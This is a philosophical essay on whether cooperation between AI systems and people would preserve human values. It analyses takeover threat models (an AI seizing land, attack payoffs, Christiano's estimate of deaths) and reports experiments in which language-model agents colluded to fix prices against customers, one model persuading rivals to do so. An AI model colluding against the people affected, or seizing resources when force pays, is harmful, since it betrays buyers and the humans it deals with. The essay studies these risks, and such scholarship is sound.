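David Hume argued in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that rules of justice, by which he mostly meant rules about property and promises, exist because they are useful. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property. If people were desperate, or at war with an enemy who kept no rules, the rules would serve no purpose and lapse. They are useful between these extremes, when goods are moderately scarce, people are moderately selfish, and everyone gains if everyone keeps the rules.

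Hume then imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice. They could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us. He says animals are plainly in this position. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves equally far above the American Indians, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity in dealing with them.

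*Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures can understand orders, hand over their possessions and resent their treatment. They deal with their masters all the time, yet they neither take part in the conventions of justice nor benefit from them. Greater intelligence would not help them unless it also let them make their masters feel the effects of their resentment.

The creatures also have things that their masters want. To become a party, therefore, an agent must both have something valuable and be able to withhold it. A hen lays eggs whether or not she agrees to, so the farmer does not need her consent.

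If superintelligences had the power over people that Hume's masters have over his creatures, people would have to rely on the superintelligences' compassion, which Yudkowsky's maximizer lacks.

### Those who cannot contribute

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepts that a morality based on mutual benefit excludes animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities. He is less troubled by care for the old, who have earned it through earlier work. But he thinks talk of enabling disabled people to lead productive lives conceals a problem when "the services required exceed any possible products".

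*Beyond the Social Contract* (Nussbaum, 2003) opens with that passage. The lecture is about people such as Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha has cerebral palsy and severe cognitive disabilities, and will never walk, talk or read. She loves music, sways to it, and hugs her parents. By Gauthier's measure she has nothing to bring to the bargain, but her life contains several of the goods that a defender of convergence hopes to preserve.

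Nussbaum objects that social contract theories imagine institutions designed by and for people who are roughly equal in power and ability, and deal with everyone else afterwards. Even Rawls, whose veil of ignorance hides people's talents from them, keeps Hume's account of when justice applies. The people behind the veil plan for citizens who are "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", which leaves out people with the most severe disabilities. Rawls admitted that his theory might fail in their case. Nussbaum adds that the problem affects nearly everyone, since people begin life dependent on others and often end it dependent too. In 1998 the US Department of Labor estimated that almost one household in four was caring for a relative or friend over fifty.

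Contractarians, who derive moral rules from agreement for mutual advantage, have tried to include these people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Lawrence Becker. Most disabled people can contribute if others make suitable arrangements, so everyone gains by making them. For the rest, Becker suggests insurance that pays for decent care for anyone who needs it. Suppose one person in a hundred will need care costing 50 units. If nobody knows who it will be, cover is worth at least half a unit to each person. But someone who knows that their own risk is one in a thousand may be willing to pay little more than 0.05 units, and an insurer would charge someone already disabled the full 50. The insurance therefore depends on people not knowing, or agreeing to ignore, whether they will pay for care or receive it, and a superintelligence knows that it will never be a frail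 human being.

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis reply that cooperation depends on trust, which reduces the need for enforcement, and that people who rely on carers help create that trust by setting aside their fear of betrayal. This is a contribution when carers value a trusting relationship. But a paperclip maximizer would value people's trust only while it made them easier to deal with or deceive.

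In the encyclopedia's example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts that his dog Rosko has moral standing of his own. Rosko can't bargain or keep a promise, but he gains protection because Bob loves him and Jane wants something from Bob. Bob could have made the same demand on behalf of a string quartet or a collection of paperclips. Julia Tanner objects that an animal's standing would then depend on which animals the bargainers like and how much inconvenience they will accept. In any bargain between people and machines, the things people value would be in Rosko's position. If Bob stopped caring about music, or Jane stopped needing Bob, the agreement would give her no reason to protect music.

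Nussbaum thinks the contract tradition misdescribes people. She sees a person as a social animal whose own good includes the good of others, and she cites the growing inclusion of disabled people as evidence that people "do aim at justice for its own sake". The evidence is fairly good, because mutual advantage alone would hardly explain the care that people with the most severe disabilities now receive. But it is evidence about human beings, whose concern for the weak did not have to come from a bargain.

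### When taking beats trading

An agent may also gain from trading with people but gain more by robbing them. In the earlier example of food and compute, the human grows 2 units of food an hour, eats one and sells the other to the AI. The AI would have to give up 2 units of compute to make a unit of food itself, so the trade saves it at most 2 units of compute an hour, even if it gives nothing in return. If it gives one unit of compute for the food, it gains 1 unit an hour.

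Suppose the AI could get 5 units of compute an hour by covering the human's field with computers. It could offer to lease the field for, say, 3.5 units an hour. The human could then buy a unit of food from the AI at cost, for 2 units of compute, and have 1.5 left over without working. Or the AI could take the field. The human could still make compute by hand and trade it for food, but would get only half a unit of food an hour.

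| | Human gets per hour | AI gains per hour, in compute |
|---|---|---|
| No dealings | 1 food, 0.5 compute | 0 |
| Trade in food | 1 food, 1 compute | 1 |
| AI leases the field | 1 food, 1.5 compute | 1.5 |
| AI takes the field | At most 0.5 food | 5 |

Comparative advantage doesn't rule out the theft in the last row. It explains why two agents do better by trading than by having no contact, but in both cases each keeps what it owns. It even explains why the human and the AI would keep trading after the theft, while the human slowly starved. The field is more productive with computers on it whether the AI leases it or takes it, and only the human's power to refuse makes the AI share the gain.

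Taking pays better than dealing when

L − k > g,

where L is what the AI gets from the field, k is the cost of seizing and holding it, and g is the gain from the best voluntary deal. With the lease at 3.5, the AI does better by taking the field if that costs it less than 3.5 units an hour. Police, weapons and the distrust of other agents can all raise k. A low k hurts the human even if nobody attacks, because it improves the AI's disagreement point. If seizing the field would cost 3, the AI can get 2 units an hour by force, so it will refuse to pay more than 3 in rent.

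People can also lose the field without any force. If the human is a tenant, the landlord will want whatever the AI would pay, which could be almost 5 units of compute an hour. The human's whole harvest is worth only 4 to the AI, so the AI would outbid the human even if the human offered all of it and everyone respected everyone else's property.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, gives a reason for more optimism in *We don't trade with ants* (2023). The essay responds to the common claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Grace argues that ants could do many useful things for us, such as cleaning narrow pipes or staying out of kitchens, and that the main obstacle to trading with them is that we can't talk to them. AI systems can talk to people, so they might buy human work even if it were worth very little.

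Grace is right that a great difference in ability doesn't by itself rule out trade. Being able to talk makes more deals possible and so raises g. But the human and the AI in the table can already talk, and taking is still worth more than three times as much as the lease. If people could talk to ants, they might hire some to clean pipes, but they would still have to decide whether to pay a colony to move or build over its nest.

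### Cartels

Some cooperation works by making outsiders worse off. In a cartel, sellers who would otherwise compete agree to keep their prices high. Suppose two firms make a product at a cost of 2 per unit, and customers buy 10 − p units at a price of p. Competition drives the price down to 2, so the firms sell 8 units and make no profit. If both charge 6, they sell 4 units and share a profit of 16. The customers lose 24, because they pay more for the 4 units they still buy and go without the other 4.

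"Charge 6" is a cooperative norm by the definition used here, since both parties do better when both keep it. It is also about as stable as the norm in Yudkowsky's dilemma. A firm that slightly undercuts the other can take nearly the whole profit of 16 once, but then competition returns and it earns nothing. Using the earlier formula for permanent retaliation, each firm keeps to the agreement if

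δ ≥ (16 − 8)/(16 − 0) = 1/2.

With n firms, the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, so ten firms must each value the next round at least nine tenths as much as the present one. This makes larger cartels harder to hold together. The condition does not include the customers' losses.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had large language models set prices for rival firms in a simulated market over many rounds. They instructed the models to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The models soon charged more than competing firms would. Small differences in the wording of the instructions greatly affected prices. The models also appeared to set prices so as to avoid a price war, which helped to keep prices up.

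A later study, *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), found that models acting as sellers colluded more when they could message one another, though some did so much more readily than others. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices while running a simulated vending-machine business. The customers in these experiments were imaginary and the models had instructions to make money, so the results don't show how the same models would behave if told to consider buyers too. They do show models cooperating with one another without extending that cooperation to the buyers who paid the higher prices.

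People have cooperated against outsiders on a much larger scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two books that apply the idea of a social contract to oppression. Carole Pateman's book describes an agreement among men to dominate women, and Charles Mills's describes an agreement among white people to dominate everyone else. In Mills's account, members of the dominant group value one another's lives more highly than other people's, keep political power for themselves, and regard the others as less intelligent. A contractarian can answer that such agreements are irrational, because the excluded people can contribute and everyone could gain from including them. But the dominant group gains from inclusion only if a fair share of free people's work is worth more to it than what it can extract by force, and slaveholders who compared the two usually kept their slaves.

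### What a defender of cooperation concedes

Hutchins acknowledges much of this in the third part of *Morality as Cooperation*, where he lists ways his scheme could fail. One is an imbalance of power. He points out that a few weaker people acting together can bring down the strongest individual, so a person who wants power has to win others over. But a country that conquers another immediately gets its land, factories and workers. Hutchins thinks AI systems may be more like countries than people, with memory or computing power in place of territory. Dominating others would then be a real alternative to cooperating with them.

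Another is self-sufficiency. North Korea, and Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, gave up most of the benefits of foreign trade and survived. Hutchins expects AI systems to keep cooperating with people who provide something useful, such as data centre maintenance. He thinks the danger would rise dramatically if the human share of the economy fell below some threshold. In the field example, g would then be close to zero, and people's safety would depend almost entirely on k.

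Hutchins's last difficulty concerns what he calls the moral sphere, the set of beings whose interests an agent takes into account. He tests a rule by asking whether it would be good for the group if everyone followed it, so he has to know who belongs to the group before he can apply the test. He would like the sphere to be as large as practical, but says he can't justify this from first principles. Including wild animals would clearly be better for the animals but might not be better for people. Asking what is best for the group can't settle whether to include them, because the answer depends on which group is meant. Hutchins concludes that his framework replaces the problem of making AI serve human interests with the problem of defining the moral sphere.

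He observes that most animal species are in decline unless people keep them as pets or food. The exceptions are not very reassuring, because although people keep billions of chickens for eggs and meat, the chickens have little of the life they would choose. An AI that needed people to repair its data centres would have reason to keep those people alive and skilled, and to let them sing if that made them work better.

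Hutchins suggests several remedies. Governments can limit private force and large concentrations of wealth, and can give people votes that don't depend on either. Trade can make groups need one another. He warns, however, that these protections can break down, and that agents who cooperate purely from self-interest resemble psychopaths, who behave well only while it benefits them. Building empathy into AI systems might help, although agents that shed it could outcompete those that kept it. But he notes that empathy has survived in most people, perhaps because they avoid or punish those who lack it.

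### Legal rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a way to keep people and AI systems useful to each other. They model humanity and an AI with different goals as players who can each attack or hold back. An attack permanently disables an unprepared opponent. Their illustrative payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

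| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make enforceable contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI whose owners may delete or retrain it whenever they like has little to lose by attacking, but if it can expect years of profitable contracts, both it and its customers have a good deal to lose.

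We can add contracts to the model. Suppose they are worth 150 a year to each side for as long as peace lasts, and each side values next year's gains at 95 per cent of this year's. The contracts are then worth 150/(1 − 0.95) = 3,000, which raises the payoff from mutual peace to 6,000 each. Neither side now gains by attacking one that holds back. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack first. If q is the probability that the other side will hold back, holding back is better when

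6,000q > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), or q > 1/2.

Contracts therefore remove the temptation to attack a peaceful partner, but not the fear of being attacked. They must also stay valuable. If they are worth only 50 a year to the AI, peace is worth 4,000 to it, and attacking is again its best choice whatever people do. Salib and Goldstein have in mind moderately powerful AI systems, which do not far surpass people at everything. The proposal looks weaker for later systems that could replace human work cheaply.

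Law might protect people even then. If many AI systems held property under the same law as people, an AI system that robbed people would threaten the security of the other AI systems, and they might stop it. This would raise k without requiring people to produce anything. But the AI systems could also agree on a law that protected only themselves, as the masters do in Hart's example.

If the proposal works, it preserves human goods the way Bob's agreement preserves Rosko. People who keep their land and income can use them for music. The law would protect a warehouse of paperclips just as well, and neither side has to care about what the other owns.

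### Slight kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people might survive even with nothing to trade. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he suggested that an AI that took over the world might be very slightly kind, caring a little about whether weak agents get what they want. It might devote a millionth or a trillionth of its resources to them. Soares grants that even a trillionth, used in precisely the right way, would have a decent chance of giving the people now alive an enjoyable future.

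Christiano's main evidence is that people are slightly kind. Many care somewhat about what cows want, not just about having cows to look at, and he thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of weak creatures. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we have observed, though it might be different. Its training would include much writing by kind people, and would often reward it for being kind or seeming so. Such slight kindness would also take so few resources that competition would hardly select against it.

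Christiano answers the objection that people are projecting a human peculiarity onto machines by pointing out that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind. He says the objection would be sound against an argument that an AI will probably like art because humans do, since people ask about art only because they happen to like it. He thus doesn't expect machines to share art, one of the central human goods, but hopes they will care about creatures who have it. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

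Soares doubts that people have the kind of kindness Christiano describes. If he could satisfy the preferences of all fish for five dollars, he might pay, but not if he could use the same money to help them grow into beings who understood friendship. He thinks that people who met a young alien civilisation would rather teach it about friendship than give it whatever it asked for. People's own values partly determine how they help others, and an AI with different values might reshape people in ways they would hate.

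There are also many ways to satisfy someone's preferences. An AI might grant everyone's wishes and leave only the most careful people alive and well. It might serve the preferences people state, the ones their behaviour reveals, or those they would have after long reflection. Soares asks what it would do for a baby, and whether it would let the baby grow up. He adds that needing few resources isn't much protection for people if the AI can use those resources for something similar that it likes slightly better.

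According to Christiano, Yudkowsky traces human kindness to a long list of accidents, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of using empathy to understand other minds, and infers that an AI is very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano argues instead that if kindness has ten plausible causes, it can't be very strange, and minds with different histories will probably have their own causes of kindness.

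Christiano is more convincing about confidence, since neither side has a theory that could justify putting the probability of kindness close to zero. But humanity is a single case, so it can't show that kindness is likely either, especially since human kindness developed among creatures who needed one another. Soares's doubts about what the AI would take people to want seem harder to answer. A slightly kind AI could preserve human music without liking it, as long as it understood that people wanted music and let them go on wanting it. This kindness would be what Hume described as the compassion of the strong for the weak, and the gains from cooperation don't explain why the AI would have it.

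### Respect that does not depend on power

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), whose title uses his name for the paperclip maximizer, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how people should treat agents with different values. He thinks discussions of AI risk often make humans sound like paperclippers with better taste, who would also turn the universe into their favourite stuff if they could. A nice agent, in his sense, gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. It would not kill a weaker civilisation that wanted to live, even if it could do so safely and had a better use for the land.

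Carlsmith would give weight to others' preferences in roughly the way political liberalism does. People would respect one another's bodies, property and private lives, help one another when they easily can, and otherwise tolerate tastes they don't share. He is inclined to extend this respect even to AI systems that may not be conscious. But he rejects the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, partly because it would make us serve sadists.

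Carlsmith's main example is a group of people whose great passion is making paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and stack boxes of paperclips in their backyards. A liberal society has no more reason to interfere with them than with stamp collectors or fans of noise music. Carlsmith then supposes that they are unusually productive and well organised, and gradually come to own most of the world by entirely fair means. They never harm anyone, and everyone else keeps a large and secure backyard for other pursuits, but most of the future's resources become paperclips.

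Carlsmith calls this outcome a catastrophic waste, but insists that it is a different kind of problem from murder. People may use force against an AI that attacks them. They may compete with peaceful paperclip makers for unclaimed resources, but would become aggressors if they seized the paperclip factories to make something better. Machines could therefore treat people impeccably and still leave hardly any of the universe for what people value. The argument from convergence conflates how machines treat people with how much room they leave for people's values.

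The respect Carlsmith describes doesn't depend on what the weaker side can offer, so it would cover Hume's creatures, Sesha and a humanity that had become economically useless. He also sees practical advantages in it, since free and tolerant societies attract talented people and waste less on conflict. There may also be important stages in AI development when humans and AI systems have roughly comparable power and both gain from a reputation for fairness. But he recognises that these advantages could disappear once one side was much stronger. He doesn't claim that many kinds of agent would converge on his ethic, and he says that deciding where its boundaries lie probably requires specifically human values.

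Carlsmith allows that a world where everyone respects boundaries could keep its property rights and democratic laws and still lose love, joy, beauty and even consciousness. He argues that those things will last only if agents who care about them have enough power to keep them going.

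## Whether cooperating gives agents new values

If love and beauty will last only while powerful agents care about them, it matters how agents come to care. Cooperation might give them these values. Economists usually take preferences as given, and most of the arguments so far have done the same, but people learn much of what they want by living with others. A child who shares her toys because her parents insist may grow up to enjoy giving. If machines changed in a similar way, a group that began by trading steel for paperclips might end up caring about friendship, and the things humans value could survive.

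The substitution test can't answer this objection, because it holds each set of aims fixed while the agents deal with each other. The objection also threatens the middle thesis, that cooperative norms fit almost any values that leave room for mutual gain, which would be false if agents could go on cooperating only by becoming fond of one another. But a defender of step 5 of the argument from convergence has to show both that cooperation changes what agents want for its own sake and that the new wants include goods such as art and play.

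### Seven behaviours in sixty societies

Much of the evidence about people comes from tests of Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, on which Hutchins built his own. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the prediction of Curry's theory that people everywhere regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good: helping one's family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property. Each comes from a standard problem in biology or game theory. For instance, dividing disputed resources solves Nash's bargaining problem, and respecting superiors resembles the way a weaker animal gives way to a stronger one before either gets hurt.

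Curry and colleagues took a standard sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' writings. The societies came from six regions and included the Maasai, the Hopi and the Highland Scots. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained anthropologist had stayed in each for more than a year. The researchers searched for material on ethics and norms and found 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the researchers read all of them and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant, and the three then discussed their differences until they agreed.

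People approved of the cooperative behaviour in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a sign that the thief feared nobody, although seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk as respecting property.

Approval was fairly easy to find, because readers could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights". For the division of disputed resources, the third reader at first also counted ordinary sharing, and so agreed with the other two not much more often than chance. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven behaviours in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, so a people may have had a rule that no anthropologist recorded. The researchers also had the impression that societies ranked the seven differently, for instance when revenge threatened the group's peace.

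Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the survey to 256 societies in *Moral universals*. They listed words associated with each behaviour, such as "clan", "give-and-take" and "split the difference", and had a program count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. To check the method, they compared its results with the earlier readers' judgements. The program correctly identified whether a behaviour was present roughly 80 per cent of the time, but most of the paragraphs it marked were false positives. It marked 579 paragraphs as about helping family, but the readers had found that behaviour in only 110 of them.

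| Behaviour | 60 societies, human readers | Same 60, computer | All 256, computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (the computer also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

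Alfano and colleagues argue that the program overcounts the behaviours by about as much in the new societies as in the old ones, so the behaviours are probably about as common in both. That is reasonable, but a word count is weak evidence of approval, because a paragraph can mention clans without praising anyone for loyalty. Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found many examples of the expected values and a few apparent exceptions. The !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and treat healers as heroes, while Bedouin, Pashtun and Greek sources describe people who admire a daring thief.

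Still, these studies make it hard to believe that morality varies without limit. For human beings, they support step 3, the claim that cooperative norms will resemble familiar parts of morality. They are less reassuring about a superintelligence, because the coding instructions counted taking revenge, favouring one's own group and going to war in its defence as cooperative, and required only that people not steal "from your group at least". Machines that kept all seven rules could look after one another, take what they wanted from people, and expect people to obey them as superiors.

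Agents who agree that fairness is good can still each choose the version of it that suits them. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, in comments published with the first study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and then divided their joint earnings. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money by work, and the other thought equal shares were fairer. Curry and colleagues accept this, since they expect people to prefer whichever available cooperative arrangement benefits them most.

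### What the surveys leave out

The psychologist Paul Bloom, another commentator, pointed out that people moralise more than cooperation. He doubts that any culture is indifferent to what happens to the corpses of loved ones, and says that none is indifferent to sex. If people catch a man having sex with a pig, they aren't angry because he is a bad cooperator. Smith and Kurzban added that some moral rules prevent cooperation or do great harm. Bans on selling kidneys stop exchanges that would benefit both sides, and the Indian rule against killing cows has, they say, led to overgrazing that starves people and cattle.

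*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also objects that Curry's theory neglects the disgust behind many rules of purity. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether theories that look for universal moral foundations cover all the concerns in non-Western societies. It proposes starting instead from lists of acts that traditional societies believed would bring divine punishment.

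In reply, Curry and colleagues suggest that rules about corpses protect public health, and that much of sexual morality solves problems of cooperation, such as keeping couples together to raise children. They suggest the cow taboo may exist because people see cows as family, a badge of group identity, benefactors who deserve gratitude, or a sign of wealth. Any of these could be right, but horses would make an equally good badge. Cooperation might therefore explain why a people has a taboo without explaining why the taboo protects cows, as with the simulated berry-pickers' taboo on a harmless berry.

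The criticism that matters most for step 5 comes from the philosopher David Wong, who thinks morality also gives people ideals of a worthwhile life, which can require more than cooperation does. Confucians, for example, admire a ritual of greeting or mourning partly for how gracefully someone performs it. Curry and colleagues answer that people have many goals, "only some of which are cooperative", and that the most fulfilling life would presumably achieve them all. On their view, the love of beauty lies outside morality, so it is no counterexample to their theory. But for the same reason, the theory gives no reason to predict that cooperating machines would love beauty.

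The surveys could hardly have found such goods, because the readers recorded only conduct that people called right, wrong or a duty. If a people sang every evening but didn't think anyone had to, the readers would not have recorded it. Bloom asks why we treat cooperation as a duty instead of just liking it, as most of us like ice cream. He infers that the demands of cooperation can't by themselves explain how morality arose, since rats and dogs also cooperate, presumably with no idea of duty. People seek out most human goods, such as music, jokes and the company of friends, more from enjoyment than from duty.

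Cooperation may still explain part of why people have these goods. The table roughly lists what cooperation can and can't explain.

| Good | How it can help people cooperate | What this leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Love and friendship | Relatives and friends help one another | Why people go on loving those who can no longer help them |
| Beauty | Songs and ceremonies bring a group together | Why someone walking alone stops to look at a sunset |
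| Knowledge | Groups share useful discoveries | Why anyone wants to know how the universe began |
| Play | Children learn to follow rules and judge partners | Why adults play patience by themselves |
| Purity and the sacred | Shared taboos show who belongs | Why the taboo protects cows and not horses |
| Conscious enjoyment | Pleasure can reward helpful behaviour | Why anyone has to feel the reward |

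Something other than cooperation may explain some of these gaps. Octopuses live mostly alone and still explore their surroundings and play with objects, so curiosity can evolve in animals that have no partners. An AI might become curious for similar reasons, in which case its curiosity would not be evidence that cooperation creates values.

### Millidge's argument from competition

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition among a great many AI systems, with none able to dominate the rest, might produce values we would recognise. The usual worry, which he took from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that competition will eliminate every value that doesn't help a system survive and copy itself. Millidge replied that fierce competition produced human values. He also pointed to plankton, which compete in a nearly uniform ocean without a single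 perfect species taking over. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to counter it, and this leaves openings for different ways of living.

Millidge explains affection and friendship as ways to gain partners, and play and curiosity as ways to explore. He explains anger as a way to punish cheats, and envy as a way to keep any one member of a group from becoming too powerful. He sees versions of these drives in many mammals, so he doubts that they are unique to humans. Societies then built abstract values such as justice, duty and charity on these drives, and taught them to each generation because they help large groups cooperate. He thinks a society of AI systems might well invent something similar.

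His step from cooperation to values depends on agents having limited computing power. In principle, an agent could work out on every occasion whether it would gain by stealing. People can't do this reliably, so they follow the rule "thou shalt not steal", which works well on average. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to steal. On 10 of them it would get away with the theft and gain 5 units, and on the other 90 its neighbours would catch it and it would lose 5. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, stealing every time loses 400 units, so it does better never to steal. Now suppose it can find out in advance whether a theft is safe, at a cost of c units each time. Checking every chance and taking only the safe ones brings

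10 × 5 − 100c = 50 − 100c,

which is better than never stealing if c is below 0.5. An agent that finds thinking costly does best with a rule, and may come to value honesty for itself. If thinking is cheap enough, the agent does better by working out each case.

Millidge himself lists several possible differences between AI systems and people, including large gaps in power, that could keep such values from developing. The third column of the table shows how each difference would affect cooperation itself.

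| How AI systems might differ from people | Effect on values | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| One is far more powerful than the others | It has less need of norms for dealing with them | Shrinks, unless the others unite against it |
| They can read one another's minds | Values that guard against cheating lose their use | Grows |
| They can merge | Rules between separate agents lose their use | Gives way to a single agent |
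| Each pursues one goal over a very long time | Fewer deals benefit both sides, so fewer norms develop | Shrinks |
| They have enough computing power to work out each case | Calculation replaces rules of thumb | Continues, perhaps without a single betrayal |

In the second and fifth rows, machines cooperate at least as well as people do but don't need many of the values that help people cooperate. Millidge also expects AI systems to be unusually good at cooperating, because they could share thoughts directly, remember one another's conduct for longer, and inspect one another for signs of deceit. So the abilities that would help machines cooperate may also keep them from becoming much like us.

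He is more hopeful about merging. A mind that grew by absorbing others would need to offer values they could accept, which he compares to how liberal societies brought together people of different beliefs. But it would only have to appeal to the minds it wanted to absorb, so if people had nothing to add to it, it could grow without offering them anything.

### Friends and useful allies

When the talk appeared on LessWrong, several readers accepted that social drives are useful but doubted that they would look like ours. One thought evolution could have solved the same problems in many other ways. Another species of tool-using omnivores might have social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Affection can also range from an animal associating a companion with food to human friendship, which includes shared rituals, particular emotions and a wish for the friend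 to do well. A trading partner needs to be reliable, but that may require only simple attachment or none at all.

Another reader recalled a mistake that Yudkowsky attributed to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought an AI that wanted to compress its sensory data would do science and create art. Science does reveal patterns that make data easier to compress, but the AI could do far better by building devices that send it long streams of encrypted zeros and then reveal the key. Similarly, friendship and play might help a competing AI more than doing nothing, but something quite unlike either might help it most.

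The same reader also distinguished what people want for its own sake from habits they have learned because they work. As a child he habitually asked his parents for lifts, and he stopped when it was no longer useful. An ally who cooperates out of habit will also stop when cooperating is no longer useful. He may take a little longer to betray his partner than an ally who calculates every move, but neither is a real friend. Someone else said Millidge had the order wrong, since friends cooperate because they already value each other.

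This seems right about habits, but usefulness did lead to final values in human beings. Parents love children who will never repay them. Genes that made parents fond of their children spread because the fondness helped those genes survive, and parents can't switch it off when it becomes inconvenient. Training could leave an AI system with attachments that are just as hard to remove, and a system that was truly fond of someone might not want to remove them. Whether this happens probably depends more on how developers build and train the system than on how much it cooperates afterwards.

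Other readers asked who would belong to the machines' society. One reader could easily imagine machines with reputations, coalitions and even something like affection and play, but saw no good reason to expect that society to include people, or machines with conscious experience. The reader noted that corporations are useful, have identities and reputations, and make agreements, but said a world of nothing but corporations would be dead. A second reader expected people not to survive in the futures Millidge describes, because fast-copying, selfish systems would exploit human willingness to cooperate. This reader thought the interesting cooperation would begin only after those systems had lost out to better cooperators.

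When asked, Millidge conceded that competition does not systematically produce goodness. He claimed only that it can produce good things and did so in human evolution. He still suspects that many kinds of agents will tend towards cooperation, but he granted that this cooperation need not involve humans or lead to the kind of values we think of as good. His remaining claim is about what could happen, which is much weaker than the prediction in step 5.

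### An AI that rewrites its own goals

An AI system might also change its values on purpose. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that an artificial general intelligence could have reason to alter its utility function to cooperate and bargain better, and to make more convincing promises and threats. Other agents must be able to see at least part of the function, or the change won't affect how they treat the AI. This would be an exception to Omohundro's claim that AI systems will protect their goals, because the AI would achieve more of its original goals by adding a new one.

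Yudkowsky's dilemma can illustrate which changes in values would benefit an agent. Suppose the humans choose first, and the maximizer sees their choice before making its own. Suppose also that the humans can read the maximizer's utility function and that the maximizer can't undo a change to it.

If the maximizer values only paperclips, it will take the extra share whatever the humans do, so they take theirs too. Now suppose it rewrites itself to value human lives, with a billion lives worth more than half a paperclip. It will then always leave the extra share alone, because this saves two billion more people and loses only one paperclip. The humans know this, so they take the extra share. The maximizer does better if it comes to value reciprocity instead. If answering cooperation with cooperation is worth more than one paperclip to it, it will do whatever the humans do, so they will cooperate.

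| What the maximizer comes to value | Lives saved | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips only | 1 billion | 1 |
| Paperclips and human lives | 3 billion | 0 |
| Paperclips and reciprocity | 2 billion | 2 |

A maximizer that chooses new values in order to get more paperclips will choose reciprocity. Cooperation then gives it something new to want for its own sake, so preferences are not always fixed in advance. But the new value concerns how the other side behaves. The maximizer would make the same change, and be just as loyal a partner, if it faced the regime that wanted the substance as a poison. If it cared about the humans' lives, it would lose every paperclip because they would exploit that concern, much as a loving partner received less than half in the bargains described earlier. Kinder humans might refuse to exploit it, and it would then lose fewer paperclips by caring about them.

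The possibility of a permanent change supports the case for convergence. If an AI became committed to reciprocity while it still needed people, it might continue to treat them well after it had grown much stronger. To rely on this, people would have to understand its utility function and be sure that nothing could reverse the change. Soares thought they would lack similar knowledge of an AI's mind. Reciprocity would also protect them only while the AI still counted what they did as cooperation.

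If the AI did adopt some of its partners' values, it would have most reason to please those who could help or harm it most. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that AIs in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, one designed to make other agents treat them favourably. If most of those agents were machines, the function would be suited to dealing with machines. It might include a taste for revenge, because a threat is more believable from an agent that would enjoy carrying it out. They say that nothing in their analysis weakens the case for worrying about artificial general intelligence.

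### Values learned from human writing

Another of Millidge's reasons for optimism does not depend on AI systems cooperating with one another. He says large language models understand abstract human values very well because people have expressed those values in the text the models train on. Sekatskaya and Christiano have similar hopes for what AI systems may inherit from human text. A model trained on love letters, poems and chess manuals has been exposed to nearly every good in the earlier table, including the parts that cooperation leaves unexplained. If such a model came to care about these human goods, they would have much better prospects than cooperation alone can give them.

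But this would happen because of what people wrote. If another species cooperated as well as we do but filled its libraries with praise for stacking stones, a model trained on those libraries might be just as honest and fair as one trained on ours, and care about stacks of stones. Agents that have never met human culture should come to love something like music after enough dealings with one another if cooperation supplies the values, but not if the text does.

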